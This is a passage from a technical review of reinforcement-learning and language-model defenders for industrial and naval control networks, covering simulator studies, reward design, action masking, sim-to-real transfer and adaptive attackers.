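The semi-random policy's result is the most informative because it shows that a defender can ignore every alert and still save all 50 PLCs. Saving them is therefore not a hard test, at least against this attacker. The scripted attacker needs to control several machines at once, and constant random cleaning seems to be enough to keep removing them from its control. The comparison then depends on disruption, and the agent caused 29% less disruption than the playbook.

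That advantage is real but modest. In the evaluation, the agent scored 2,149.9 points and the playbook 2,142.6, out of a possible 2,200. The team wrote the playbook themselves and included only responses to single alerts. A security engineer might have closed some of the gap with a week of tuning.

A disruption cost of 0.15 is not small either. It equals 15 workstation reboots or three workstation re-images every hour, for months, on a network with 33 computers. The average does not show which actions the agent took. If they were mostly simple scans, which have the same disruption cost as reboots, staff might barely notice them. If a third of the cost came from re-imaging workstations, the agent would wipe one every hour. A plant owner would need to know which actions the agent takes before deploying it, because needless shutdowns are expensive.

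The expert rules protected PLCs less well than the semi-random policy even though they had the filter's estimates, so good information about the attacker was evidently not enough by itself. The agent had the same estimates, lost no PLCs and caused less than half the disruption.

The attacker behaved differently in two further tests. In one, it moved on to each new phase sooner, with fewer machines in reserve. The playbook then lost an average of 0.45 PLCs per run, while the agent still lost none and its disruption cost stayed at about 0.15. That average could mean one PLC lost in nearly half the runs, or ten lost in one run out of 22, and the second would be much worse for most plants. In the other test, the attacker became better at hiding its traces. Both defenders eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner and more sharply.

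These results are good evidence that the agent did not simply memorise one attack schedule, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against real intruders. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a loss are compatible with up to 3% of attacks succeeding, even if they all follow the same script. Mern and colleagues left adversarial training, in which the attacker also learns, to future work, so the agent has never faced an attacker that learned to counter it.

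The simulator makes two other assumptions in the defender's favour. First, the agent can always see whether a PLC is running normally. But at the Saudi plant in 2017 and the American site in the July 2026 advisory, intruders altered controllers in ways that operators could not see on their screens. Second, the simulated network leaves out the computer that runs the agent, so the attacker cannot take it over. On a real network, that computer would have permission to wipe any other machine, so a capable intruder would look for it early.

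### The same design on live traffic

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested a filter combined with a learned policy in a setting closer to real equipment than earlier work. They built a small plant out of software containers, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks exchanging genuine industrial network traffic. They recorded two weeks of this traffic to learn how each phase of an attack changes the number of packets between machines. The agent trained for about an hour in a fast simulator based on those recordings and then defended the emulated plant against three scripted attackers, one of which avoided machines the defender had just reset.

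With the filter, the agent did nearly as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. It did somewhat worse on the emulated plant than in the simulator, as the Darmstadt agent had on its heating network. Agents that worked from raw packet counts did clearly worse, and giving them four periods of data instead of one did not help.

The penalties still favour intervention. The defender loses 10 points for each half-minute step that a process stays corrupted, and 3 points for resetting it. If the corruption would otherwise last five minutes, a reset improves the expected score whenever the probability of corruption is above 3%. That would be a poor rule for a furnace, where a reset means a shutdown and a restart. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they test on an industrial partner's equipment.

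In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) compared learned defenders with human operators, which the other studies did not do. They tested defenders on virtual networks with different layouts, simulated users and an automated attacker, and penalized them for reducing availability. The learned agents beat a hand-written policy overall and came closest to the performance of human operators. They could also handle different numbers of machines without retraining.

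### Simple rewards against detailed ones

If reasonable people can set a PLC's value in the reward function twelve times higher or lower, it may be better to use a reward function with fewer such values. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested this idea in two simulators. Yawning Titan is an abstract chain of 2 to 50 machines in which every attack succeeds. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2, with 13 machines and an operational server that the attacker tries to reach.

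They trained agents on five rewards. Three were sparse, meaning that they gave points in only one or two situations:

- one point for every step in which no machine is compromised (in MiniCAGE, the attacker may hold machines in the user section)
- minus one point when every machine is compromised (in MiniCAGE, when the attacker disrupts the operational server)
- both of these together

The other two rewards were dense. One subtracted a point for each compromised machine at every step, and the other also penalized defensive actions, as most such simulators do. In MiniCAGE, the second was the standard CAGE 2 reward, and the first was not tested.

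Bates and colleagues compared agents trained on different rewards by counting compromised machines, a score that does not depend on any of the rewards. The count includes machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which ordinary scoring misses. The researchers trained 25 agents on each reward in each set-up and ran each agent 1,000 times. Lower figures are better, and the "worst 5%" columns show the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

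| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse, negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Dense, with action prices | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, detailed rewards produced much riskier policies than sparse ones. With two of the sparse rewards, fewer than half as many machines were compromised as with the detailed rewards, both on average and in the worst cases. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards lead to more effective and less risky defenders, provided the agent earns them often and they match the real goal.

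The MiniCAGE results support only part of that conclusion. The same two sparse rewards had slightly better averages there, but their bad cases were clearly worse. The attacker also disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per run under the sparse positive reward and 2.56 times under the combined one, compared with 0.03 times under the standard reward. Protecting that server is a plant owner's main reason for having a defender. Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparse agents may not have explored enough, or that the surest way to protect the server is to sacrifice the enterprise machines in front of it. They consider that sacrifice untenable in practice, and an office might agree, but a refinery might well accept it.

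The standard reward also has faults. It subtracts one point for restoring a machine and 0.1 points for each step a user machine is compromised, so a restoration must prevent ten steps of compromise to make up for its penalty. Agents trained on it mostly restored enterprise machines and neglected user machines, through which the attacker enters the network. The attacker gained high-level access to enterprise machines about 22 times per run, compared with 1.3 times under the sparse positive reward.

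Bates and colleagues also found that sparse rewards can lead to fewer disruptive actions, even without a penalty for them. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents still restored a machine in 66 of 100 steps, compared with 86 under the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, the same sparse reward produced agents that restored a machine in all 100 steps. The study's score counts compromised machines and ignores disruption, so this policy looks excellent, even though on a control network it would mean that some computer was always down.

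The order of moves also made a large difference. Simulators usually have attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, but real intruders do not follow one. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order in the 50-machine network, agents trained with even the best reward left an average of 18 machines compromised. The best of those 25 agents kept its average below one, so training can find a good policy, but an owner who trained only once would probably not get it.

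The purely negative reward failed because, as the defender improves, the disaster that triggers the penalty stops happening and the agent has nothing left to learn from. A reward that only punished explosions at a plant would have the same defect. Mern and colleagues' agent had a milder form of the problem, since it could go for months without losing a PLC whatever it did, and it learned only once the team added a signal that responded to each captured machine. The sparse positive reward also gives immediate feedback, because the points stop as soon as the attacker gains a machine it should not have. It works partly because each run starts with a clean network, and Bates and colleagues do not claim that it would suit other safety-critical tasks.

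Practitioners have started to recommend sparse rewards. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to use them where possible and to justify every penalty they do set. Two of the three people who wrote the reward study also worked on that guidance, so it is not independent support. Their advice on evaluation is easier to accept. They recommend examining which machines the attacker reached and how the defender responded, because an agent's average reward only shows how well it has learned to earn that reward.

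For a plant, a sparse reward might give one point for each hour in which every PLC runs normally, the operators can see the process and no computer is compromised. The owner would not have to decide how much a server matters relative to a controller. But a compromised office workstation would count as much as a disabled burner control, since the agent would lose the whole point for either. The owner would still have to forbid the worst actions.

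## A ship's control network and the move from simulation to hardware

Mern and colleagues tested their defender only in simulation. A British project began in much the same way but later moved its agents onto equipment that represents a warship's controls. The engineering consultancy BMT and the data science company ADSP built the agents, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded the work.

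Ships and submarines run their machinery through an integrated platform management system, a distributed control system that covers propulsion, power, steering and firefighting. A ship at sea may have nobody aboard trained to deal with a network intruder, which is the main argument for automating the response.

### Two defenders and four actions

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) describes IPMSRL, a simulator of part of such a system. Its critical nodes are the propulsion system and the chilled water plants. An attacker can infect the consoles, local operating panels, PLCs and network switches around them.

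The attacker starts on one of these outer nodes and works through twelve stages, from first access to physical damage. Each infected node acts independently, so the attack can advance on one machine while it spreads from another. Some simulated attackers move directly toward the critical nodes, and others move at random.

Two learned defenders respond. At each step, each of them takes one of four actions:

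- contain, which stops an infection from spreading beyond a node but also takes the node out of service
- eradicate, which removes the infection
- recover, which returns the node to service
- wait

The only actions the defenders can take on critical nodes are to recover them or wait, so they cannot switch off the propulsion itself. They can still contain the consoles and controllers the crew uses to command it.

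The defenders win if they remove every infection and return every node to service within 50 steps. They lose if the attacker infects a critical node, and any other outcome is a draw. Each defender has its own policy, but during training they shared a critic, the network that estimates long-run reward. They reached a perfect average after 800,000 training steps, while defenders with separate critics reached 0.966 after a million. A million training steps took about an hour.

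### When alerts go missing

Wilson and colleagues varied the probability that an alert would reach the defenders. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Because a draw counts as half a win, the average score gives only a range of possible win rates. The average game length narrows that range, since only draws last all 50 steps.

| Alerts that arrive | Mean outcome | Possible win rate | Average length (steps) |
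|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9995 | About 99.9% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 58–79% | 23.0 |
| 10% | 0.49 | Under 10% | 49.8 |
| None | 0.50 | Under 1% | 50.0 |

With perfect alerts, an attack lasts little longer than it takes to contain the infection on a single node, eradicate it and recover the node. The defenders evidently win by stopping the infection before it spreads.

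Wilson and colleagues write that the defenders won more than 97.5% of episodes when 75% of alerts arrived. That figure is correct only if the defenders lost nearly all the other episodes. If the other episodes were draws, the defenders won about 95%.

A draw could be a bad result for a ship. Without alerts, the defenders nearly always kept the attacker away from propulsion and chilled water, but they hardly ever restored the whole network. Their average reward was −4.9, compared with 0.98 when every alert arrived, so penalties for infected or contained nodes must have accumulated. The defenders may have protected the engines by leaving consoles and controllers out of service, which would have left the crew with no normal way to command the engines.

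A detection rate of 75% is also optimistic. In another simulator, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*) used detection rates they considered realistic: 50% when an attacker adds a user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The comparison is rough because the two simulators define alerts differently, but at 5% or 15% the ship's defenders would draw most of the time.

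### False alarms and a hand-written rival

In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) made the simulator harder and trained a single agent in it. In the hardest setting, each node has a 3% chance of a false alarm at every step, and a quarter of real alerts never arrive. Signs of an early infection come one or two steps late, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail.

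For comparison, the team worked with a security expert to write a rule-based defender. It follows rules to contain, clean and restore any node with an alert, starting with those next to critical equipment. The figures are average rewards, where near-perfect play scores about 1.

| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Standard RL | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
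| RL with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| RL with curriculum learning | – | – | −0.569 |
| RL with both | – | – | 0.137 |

In the easy and medium settings, the hand-written rules beat every learned agent the team tested. They failed only in the hard setting, probably because they couldn't handle the number of false alarms. If 20 nodes can raise alarms and the attacker controls one of them, the other 19 raise an average of 0.57 false alarms per step. The rules spend three actions on each alarm, which takes four attempts on average because a quarter of actions fail. The defender would therefore need more than two actions per step for false alarms alone, but it has only one. In the medium setting, the same calculation gives about 0.6 actions per step, which is manageable.

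Better rules might therefore close much of the gap. An infected node raises an alert in 75% of steps and a clean one in 3%. If alerts are independent from step to step, two in a row are 625 times as likely from an infected node as from a clean one. A rule that waited for a second consecutive alert would ignore almost all false alarms but respond slightly later. Wilson and colleagues call their hand-written defender basic and did not intend it to be perfect, so its poor score is weak evidence against rules in general.

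The best learned agent's reward of 0.137 is a large improvement on −2.791 but still far from 1. It cannot be converted into a win rate, because the reward combines the final result with penalties along the way.

### Learning in stages

Curriculum learning means training an agent on easier versions of a task first. The ship's defender trained for 850,000 steps in the easy setting, another 850,000 in the medium one and the last 800,000 in the hard one. An untrained agent acts almost at random. In the hard setting, even its correct actions often fail and many alarms point to clean nodes, so it gets little useful evidence about what works. In the easy setting, it can learn to contain, eradicate and then recover, and it can learn later which alarms to distrust.

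The agent's score fell sharply each time the setting changed, then recovered. Both agents trained for 2.5 million steps, but the standard agent spent all of them in the hard setting, so the improvement came from the order of the training, not its length.

### What masking takes away

Action masking, the method that kept Darmstadt's generators from stopping too soon, removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. On the ship, the agent may not:

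- contain or eradicate on a node that has no alert
- eradicate or recover on a node that is not contained
- contain a node that is already contained
- send a new command to a node while an earlier one is in progress
- recover a critical node that is working

In a network of 20 nodes, the agent can contain, eradicate or recover each node, which gives it 60 possible actions besides waiting. If two nodes show alerts and none is contained, the mask leaves only two of those 60, plus waiting. The agent therefore spends much less of its training on pointless actions. With the mask, it outperformed the standard agent in less than a million training steps, even though the standard agent had trained for 2.5 million.

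But the mask also blocks moves a good defender might want to make. The agent cannot disconnect a console that has raised no alert, even if all the machines around it are infected. If an intruder triggered an alert in only 5% of steps, the agent would have to wait about 20 steps on average before acting on the infected machine. The agent must also take a node out of service before cleaning it, so every repair causes an outage.

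The mask gives healthy equipment little protection when false alarms are common. At 3% per step, a clean node has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps, and each false alarm allows the agent to contain that node. Wilson and colleagues designed these masks to speed up training and make the simulation more realistic, and left safety-based masks to future work. A safety mask would have to depend on what the ship is doing as well as on the alerts. For example, it might forbid the agent to contain a propulsion controller while the ship is entering a harbour.

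As Wilson and colleagues point out, the mask also has to stay in place after training, as a safety filter does if the agent trained with it.

### Trials on real equipment

The ship project was part of Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a Dstl research programme that ended in March 2025. The consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of the defenders and, according to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, commissioned over 100 research tasks worth more than £20 million in total.

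The programme's first complete demonstration against a real attack on physical equipment used a "cyber first aid" agent from the company Exalens. The agent is meant for equipment with no security specialist nearby. It either contains a threat itself or recommends an action to a non-expert operator. The testbed combined a small mobile robot with sensors, servers and laptops. The attacker set up a hidden control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords.

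At each of these stages, the agent blocked particular connections from the attacking machine. The team judged all three responses suitable. Narrow blocks like these are much safer for a plant than isolating a whole controller, because the operator keeps every link the attacker is not using. But three examples chosen by the developers cannot show how often the agent would fail or block legitimate traffic. Exalens and Frazer-Nash later installed the agent on a drone. Frazer-Nash reports that the integration worked in the first field trials, but gives no scores.

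BMT's agents moved to a Dstl system that stands in for the platform management system of a Royal Navy ship. Dstl wrote middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the equipment, to reduce the differences between this system and the simulator. In the newsletter, Frazer-Nash describes the deployment as "what we believe to be a world first" for military industrial control systems. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls it a world-first demonstration, without the qualifier "we believe".

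Neither announcement includes the number of attacks, the share that the agents stopped or the equipment they took out of service. Secrecy may be the reason, since security classifications required much of the work to be done at Dstl's Porton Down site. The public evidence therefore shows that trained agents ran on this system, but not how well they defended it.

### Measuring harm when nobody is attacking

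The defence company QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for testing ARCD's agents and applied it to agents that other companies had trained. The agents learned in PrimAITE, a simulator of a military communications network. QinetiQ then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic version made of virtual machines.

QinetiQ judged the agents by whether the network's users could still achieve their objectives. It compared the network in normal operation, under attack without a defender, and under attack with one. It also measured any harm the defender did when there was no attack, which most scores in this field leave out.

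That last measurement can determine whether a defender is worth having. Suppose users achieve 95% of their objectives on a normal day, 60% during an attack, and 85% during an attack with the defender running. Suppose also that the defender's needless interventions reduce the normal-day figure to 90%. The defender then adds 25 percentage points during attacks and removes 5 the rest of the time, so it is a net benefit only if the network is under attack more than a sixth of the time. If attacks took up 1% of the time, the defender would be a net benefit only if it lowered the normal-day figure by less than about a quarter of a point.

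QinetiQ published no figures of this kind. It found that differences in configuration between the two environments affected the agent, and concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. Hicks and colleagues describe the same transfer, from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, as a partial success that took a great deal of engineering.

### Two gaps between the simulator and the ship

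The guidance by Hicks and colleagues came out of a workshop with 25 specialists in November 2025. It divides the simulation-to-reality gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and intruders, and the real one. The modelling gap lies in how the designers turn the defender's job into a learning task, with its observations, actions, timing and reward. Applied to IPMSRL, the division looks like this:

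| Gap | Part | In IPMSRL | On a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Network and machines | Nodes with a level of infection | Controllers running old software that may crash when someone resets them |
| Virtualisation | Users and intruders | An attacker with preset rules and some randomness | A crew that logs in and changes settings, and intruders who improvise |
| Modelling | Observations | Alerts that give the stage of infection | Logs and alarms that someone must interpret |
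| Modelling | Actions | One command contains any node | Different commands for each device |
| Modelling | Timing | Attacker and defenders move in steps, with some delays | Everyone acts at once, and a repair may take seconds or hours |
| Modelling | Reward | Wins, losses and penalties set by the designers | The ship keeps moving and its equipment stays cool |

The distinction is useful because the two gaps need different remedies. Engineers could copy the ship's network perfectly with virtual machines and still train a useless agent if they gave it information that no real sensor provides. Hicks and colleagues call such information "magic" observations. In IPMSRL, for example, a defender that acts on a node learns the node's true state of infection. The CAGE 2 simulator has a bigger magic observation. Oesch and colleagues point out that, by default, its defender sees everything the attacker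 does, and they found that an agent's performance depended heavily on how much of the attacker's activity it could detect.

Middleware like Dstl's can narrow the modelling gap by translating an agent's choices into real commands and real events into the kind of observations it was trained on. Nyberg and colleagues used a similar translation layer to put agents trained in a simulator on virtual machines. But middleware cannot supply information that the ship's sensors do not record. An agent that relies on the exact stage of an infection would have to use an estimate instead, and training in IPMSRL does not expose it to errors in such estimates.

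Timing is harder to fix afterwards because it affects what the agent learns. Most simulators treat every step as the same length. If resetting a password and rebuilding a console each take one step, the agent learns that a rebuild leaves the crew without the console for only as long as a password reset takes. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving each action a realistic duration and letting events overlap, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

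Newer simulators partly address both gaps. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) generates networks with office and OT sections and gives actions a duration. Its defenders work from event logs instead of the simulator's true state, but these logs are synthetic, so they may lack the oddities of a particular ship's equipment.

Even moving a policy from one simulator to another can reduce its performance. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) transferred learned attackers without retraining them. The attackers kept their full performance between closely matched simulators, but in another case the win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

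### Networks the agent has not seen

A conventional neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and chooses from a fixed list of actions. Adding a controller changes both, and usually means retraining the agent from scratch. Oesch and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because training takes thousands to millions of simulated rounds and every organisation's network is different.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) avoids both fixed lengths. It represents the network as a graph of connected machines, which a graph neural network condenses into a fixed-size summary. The agent chooses from a short list of general actions, and a separate step uses the available alerts to decide which machine each action applies to. In CAGE 4, a later simulator in the same series as CAGE 2, copies of one trained agent defended network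 segments of different sizes and layouts. They defended as well as a standard agent and used their actions more efficiently.

ARCD projects reported similar results. One team trained its agents on 60 network layouts and found that they could defend 20 new ones. But the language model GPT-4 had generated all 80, so the new layouts probably resembled the old ones more than two real plants resemble each other. In early results from another project, agents trained on a network of 9 machines won 88.4% of the time on a network of 50.

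All of these results come from simulations, and they concern the shape of the network more than its purpose. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent must also cope with changes in how much each component matters. Losing a chilled water plant may matter little in port but a great deal when the equipment it cools is under heavy load. A graph of connections looks the same in both cases, so the agent needs separate input about what the ship is doing.

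### Language models as defenders

ARCD also tested language models, which need no training on a particular network. The company Tulpa gave several of them different roles, such as detecting threats, predicting the attacker's next move and choosing actions. Their average score was −125.4, compared with −273 for a leading RL agent (scores closer to zero are better). But the language models often took unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and Frazer-Nash concludes that this limits their use where the risks are high.

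ADSP tested GPT-4 on the ship simulator by describing each situation to it in words, and GPT-4 won 90% of episodes. BMT's trained pair did better when at least 75% of alerts arrived, but Frazer-Nash does not give the alert rate for the GPT-4 test, so it is unclear which defends better. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and language models have improved greatly since, so these results probably understate what a language model could do on the same task in late 2026.

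Nobody has to build a simulator to train a language model, though an owner would still want one for testing. Avoiding that work matters more than the small benefit of saving an hour of computing. ADSP's agent could also explain its decisions, which may help an operator who has to approve them. But the agent relied on a cloud service, and a ship may lose its connection during an attack. ADSP's next project therefore included models that an owner can run on its own computers. It also aimed to make responses faster.

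A mask can limit a language model too, if software checks each proposed command against a list of permitted ones before it runs. This would block forbidden commands, but the model could still choose a permitted one at the wrong moment.

### No routine industrial use so far

There is no public evidence that a learned defender of this kind was in routine use on an industrial control network in 2026, though a military user or a security vendor could be running one without saying so. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous defence agents were "still not used in practice". Two years later, Nyberg and colleagues found that most studies still evaluated their agents only in simulation. BMT's web page *IPMSRL* presents the company's simulator as a tool for early-stage prototyping. QinetiQ says that military use still requires, among other things, standards for accepting an agent and better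 ways for it to work with human operators.

Learned process controllers are further ahead than learned defenders, as the distillation column at Yokkaichi shows. One reason may be that an owner can see the benefit of a process controller every day, but that of a defender only during an attack. An owner who ran a defender in advice mode for a few months would learn how often it recommended disconnecting healthy equipment. There would probably be no serious attack in that time, so the owner would still have to stage attacks on a replica to find out whether the defender can stop one.

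## Attackers who change their behaviour

Staging attacks on a replica tests a defender only against the kinds of attacker that the testers thought to include. Training has the same limit. Most of the defenders described so far learned against scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules even after the defender has worked them out, whereas a real intruder who finds one way in blocked will look for another.

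In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) have to account for what the attacker does next. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by also conditioning them on the attacker's program *c*, written P(s′ | s, a, c). If *c* changes, the agent faces a different problem from the one it learned to solve, even if the machines on the network stay the same.

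Weather and feedstock change independently of the controller, but an intruder can study the defence before choosing how to attack. No one can therefore fully describe the attacker before the defence exists. Designers also have to guess what the attacker wants. Even after the Saudi plant had tripped twice, investigators could only infer the attacker's goal.

### Two routes into a plant

A small game shows what goes wrong. An intruder can reach a plant's controllers by route A or route B, and the defender can guard only one of them at a time. An attack on the guarded route fails. An unguarded attack costs 10 on route A and 4 on route B. If the defender guards A with probability *p* and the attacker uses A with probability *q*, the expected loss is

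$$L(p,q) = 10\,q\,(1-p) + 4\,(1-q)\,p$$

Suppose the training attacker uses A 90% of the time. An agent that always guards A then loses 0.4 on average, and one that always guards B loses 9, so training leads the agent to guard A every time. Once the attacker notices and switches to B, the loss rises to 4.

The defender can prevent this by making both routes equally attractive, which requires 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, or *p* = 10/14.

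| Defender | Attacker uses A 90% of the time | Attacker always uses A | Attacker always uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guards A | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Guards A with probability 10/14 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Always guards B | 9 | 10 | 0 |

A policy's exploitability is the gap between its loss against the attacker who suits it worst and the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_{\sigma} L(\pi,\sigma) \;-\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\sigma} L(\pi',\sigma)$$

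Here π is the defender's policy and σ is the attacker's. Always guarding A has an exploitability of 4 − 2.86 = 1.14, while the mixed policy has zero exploitability. The mixed policy's price of robustness, which is the extra loss against the attacker the designers expected, is large at 2.86 − 0.4 = 2.46. An owner who thinks there is at least a 32% chance that the attacker will keep behaving as the designers expected does better on average by always guarding A.

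Another reason for a plant owner to hesitate is that the figure of 2.86 is an average over the defender's random choices, and the mixed policy leaves A unguarded 29% of the time. If 10 stands for an explosion and 4 for a week's lost production, always guarding A rules out the explosion but the "robust" mixed policy does not, so this game also needs a hard limit on irreversible losses.

Retraining an agent on the latest attacks can weaken it. An agent retrained on an attacker who always uses B learns to guard only B, and then loses 10 when the attacker returns to A. The double-oracle method avoids this cycle by keeping old policies for both sides. It finds the best mixture of each side's policies so far, trains a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, and adds both to the collection. In the two-route game it soon reaches 10/14. However, *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based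 Network Security Games* (2026) points out that finding the exact best response is intractable on a realistic network, so engineers have to use a trained approximation. A trained attacker can prove that the defender has a weakness by beating it, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't trained well enough.

### New attackers against trained defenders

Masukawa and colleagues tested how much this matters for published defenders. They trained a language model to write attack programs, see how they fared and improve them. The resulting attacker worsened the scores of four leading defenders in CAGE 4, a simulated office-type network, by an average of 628% compared with the usual scripted attacker. Scores in CAGE 4 are penalties, so a change of that size would take a defender from −100 to −728, or from −10 to about −73. The same drop in points is therefore a larger percentage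 for a defender that started with a better score. Even so, good results against the scripted attacker were a poor guide to results against an attacker that learned.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports better results. Its defenders in CAGE 2 did about as well as an earlier leading agent against attackers they had not met in training, but those attackers had not trained to beat them. In the two-route game, an attacker who used A 80% of the time would also be new to the defender, but the loss would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8. The test in which Mern and colleagues' scripted attacker moved on sooner was milder for the same reason, since that attacker had not trained to beat the defender either.

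Defenders can also catch up through retraining. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gave attackers in CAGE 2 new actions, let them learn to use these, and retrained the defenders. The retrained defenders did significantly better against the new attackers and stayed robust against the original ones.

### A learned attacker in a chemical plant

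In a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, Smith (2025) applied adversarial RL to the physical process itself. One agent attacked and another defended a customised version of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Jang and colleagues also used. Some versions of the agents chose from a fixed list of actions, while others could adjust plant variables continuously. In one variant, the defender had a digital twin, a running simulation that predicted what the plant should do next.

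The attacker usually forced a shutdown in just under three minutes by tampering with settings and sensor readings until the reactor became unstable. Some versions of the attacker disrupted the plant in as little as 25 seconds. The defender learned to leave the plant alone in normal operation, as an owner would want, but under attack it only occasionally kept the plant running longer.

Three minutes is also too short for most human responses. In the standard version of this plant, the composition analysers report only every 6 or 15 minutes, so the attack would be over before they registered it. But the experiment lets the attacker manipulate the plant directly from the start, which a real intruder could do only once the intrusion was nearly complete. The attack also usually causes a shutdown, which is far less serious than the explosion or toxic release that the Saudi intruders could have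 caused.

Smith also varied the attacker's goals, but its behaviour stayed much the same. Perhaps upsetting the reactor is the best way to do almost any kind of damage to this plant. The agent may also have found the easiest way to make the simulated plant fail and never learned others, in which case a defender trained against it would have practised for only one kind of attack.

The most useful finding for a plant may be that the digital twin and the simulated plant diverged before some of the failures. Smith suggests that security staff could treat this divergence, or unusual swings in pressure, as a sign of an attack. Staff could use either sign without knowing how the intruder got in.

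### A nuclear feedwater system as a game

The two-route game assumes that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the attacker can see which route the defender is guarding, randomising no longer helps, and the defender's best policy is to guard A and lose 4. If the defender can see the attack coming and respond in time, the loss is zero.

Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants*, compared both orders of play for the system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generator. The attacker can compromise the sensors, the main computer or the backup computer. The defender can replace the sensors with an approximate model, switch from the main computer to the backup, or switch from the backup to manual control. None of these switches can be undone. The attacker cannot compromise the approximate model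 or manual control, but both are more prone to error, so relying on them carries its own risk:

| Condition | Chance of core damage at each step |
|---|---|
| Everything normal | 1 in 100,000 |
| Approximate model in place of the sensors | 1 in 30,000 |
| Approximate model and manual control | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any part in use compromised | 1 in 1,000 |

Both sides trained for 500,000 simulated episodes. The right first response to the same intruder depended on which side moved first. When the defender moves first, it switches to the approximate model as soon as it learns of an intruder on the network, before the attacker has compromised anything. The attacker then targets the main computer. When the attacker moves first, it targets the main computer immediately, and the defender switches to the backup and later to manual control.

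The figures also give an estimate of when to retreat to manual control and the approximate model. Considering one step at a time, full retreat lowers the chance of core damage if the probability that the attacker has compromised something is above about 9%, and raises it if the probability is lower.

The learned policy may not reflect these odds well. The defender loses $10 billion for core damage, but gains or loses only $10,000 or $20,000 for most other changes of state. Each new sample replaces 40% of the previous estimate. One simulated case of core damage therefore shifts an estimate by $4 billion, but after 26 more visits to the same situation without core damage, less than $10,000 of that shift remains. Even in a compromised state, core damage occurs only about once in 1,000 visits, so for most of the training the estimates probably reflected the small incentives, including a reward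 for retreating to a fallback.

The method also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's rewards, including a gain of $10 billion from core damage. Vaddi and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to know them. An intruder who only wanted to stop the station selling electricity might act quite differently.

### False readings and lost power lines

An attacker can also target a learned process controller. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish attacks on what an agent observes from attacks on how its surroundings behave. The usual remedy for both is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an attacker interferes. In its ideal form, training looks for the policy with the best score *J* against the worst attacker in a permitted set Σ:

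$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Chung and Zhang (2026) studied false voltage readings in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*. Their agent made one decision an hour to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses (connection points). The attacker knew the agent's policy completely and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal, enough to make any healthy voltage look out of range.

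Over 50 simulated days, an agent with ordinary training allowed 650 voltage violations when its readings were accurate. A quick, crude attack raised the total to 3,000, and a stronger one that refined its false readings raised it to 5,437. After training against the stronger attack, the agent allowed no violations under either attack. An agent trained only against the weaker attack allowed none under that attack but 257 under the stronger one.

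The weaker attack reduced the agent's average reward to −23.3, compared with −20.0 for the stronger attack, even though the stronger attack caused nearly twice as many voltage violations. Engineers who used reward to choose which attack to train against would have picked the one that caused fewer violations, so they would have had to count violations directly to keep voltages safe.

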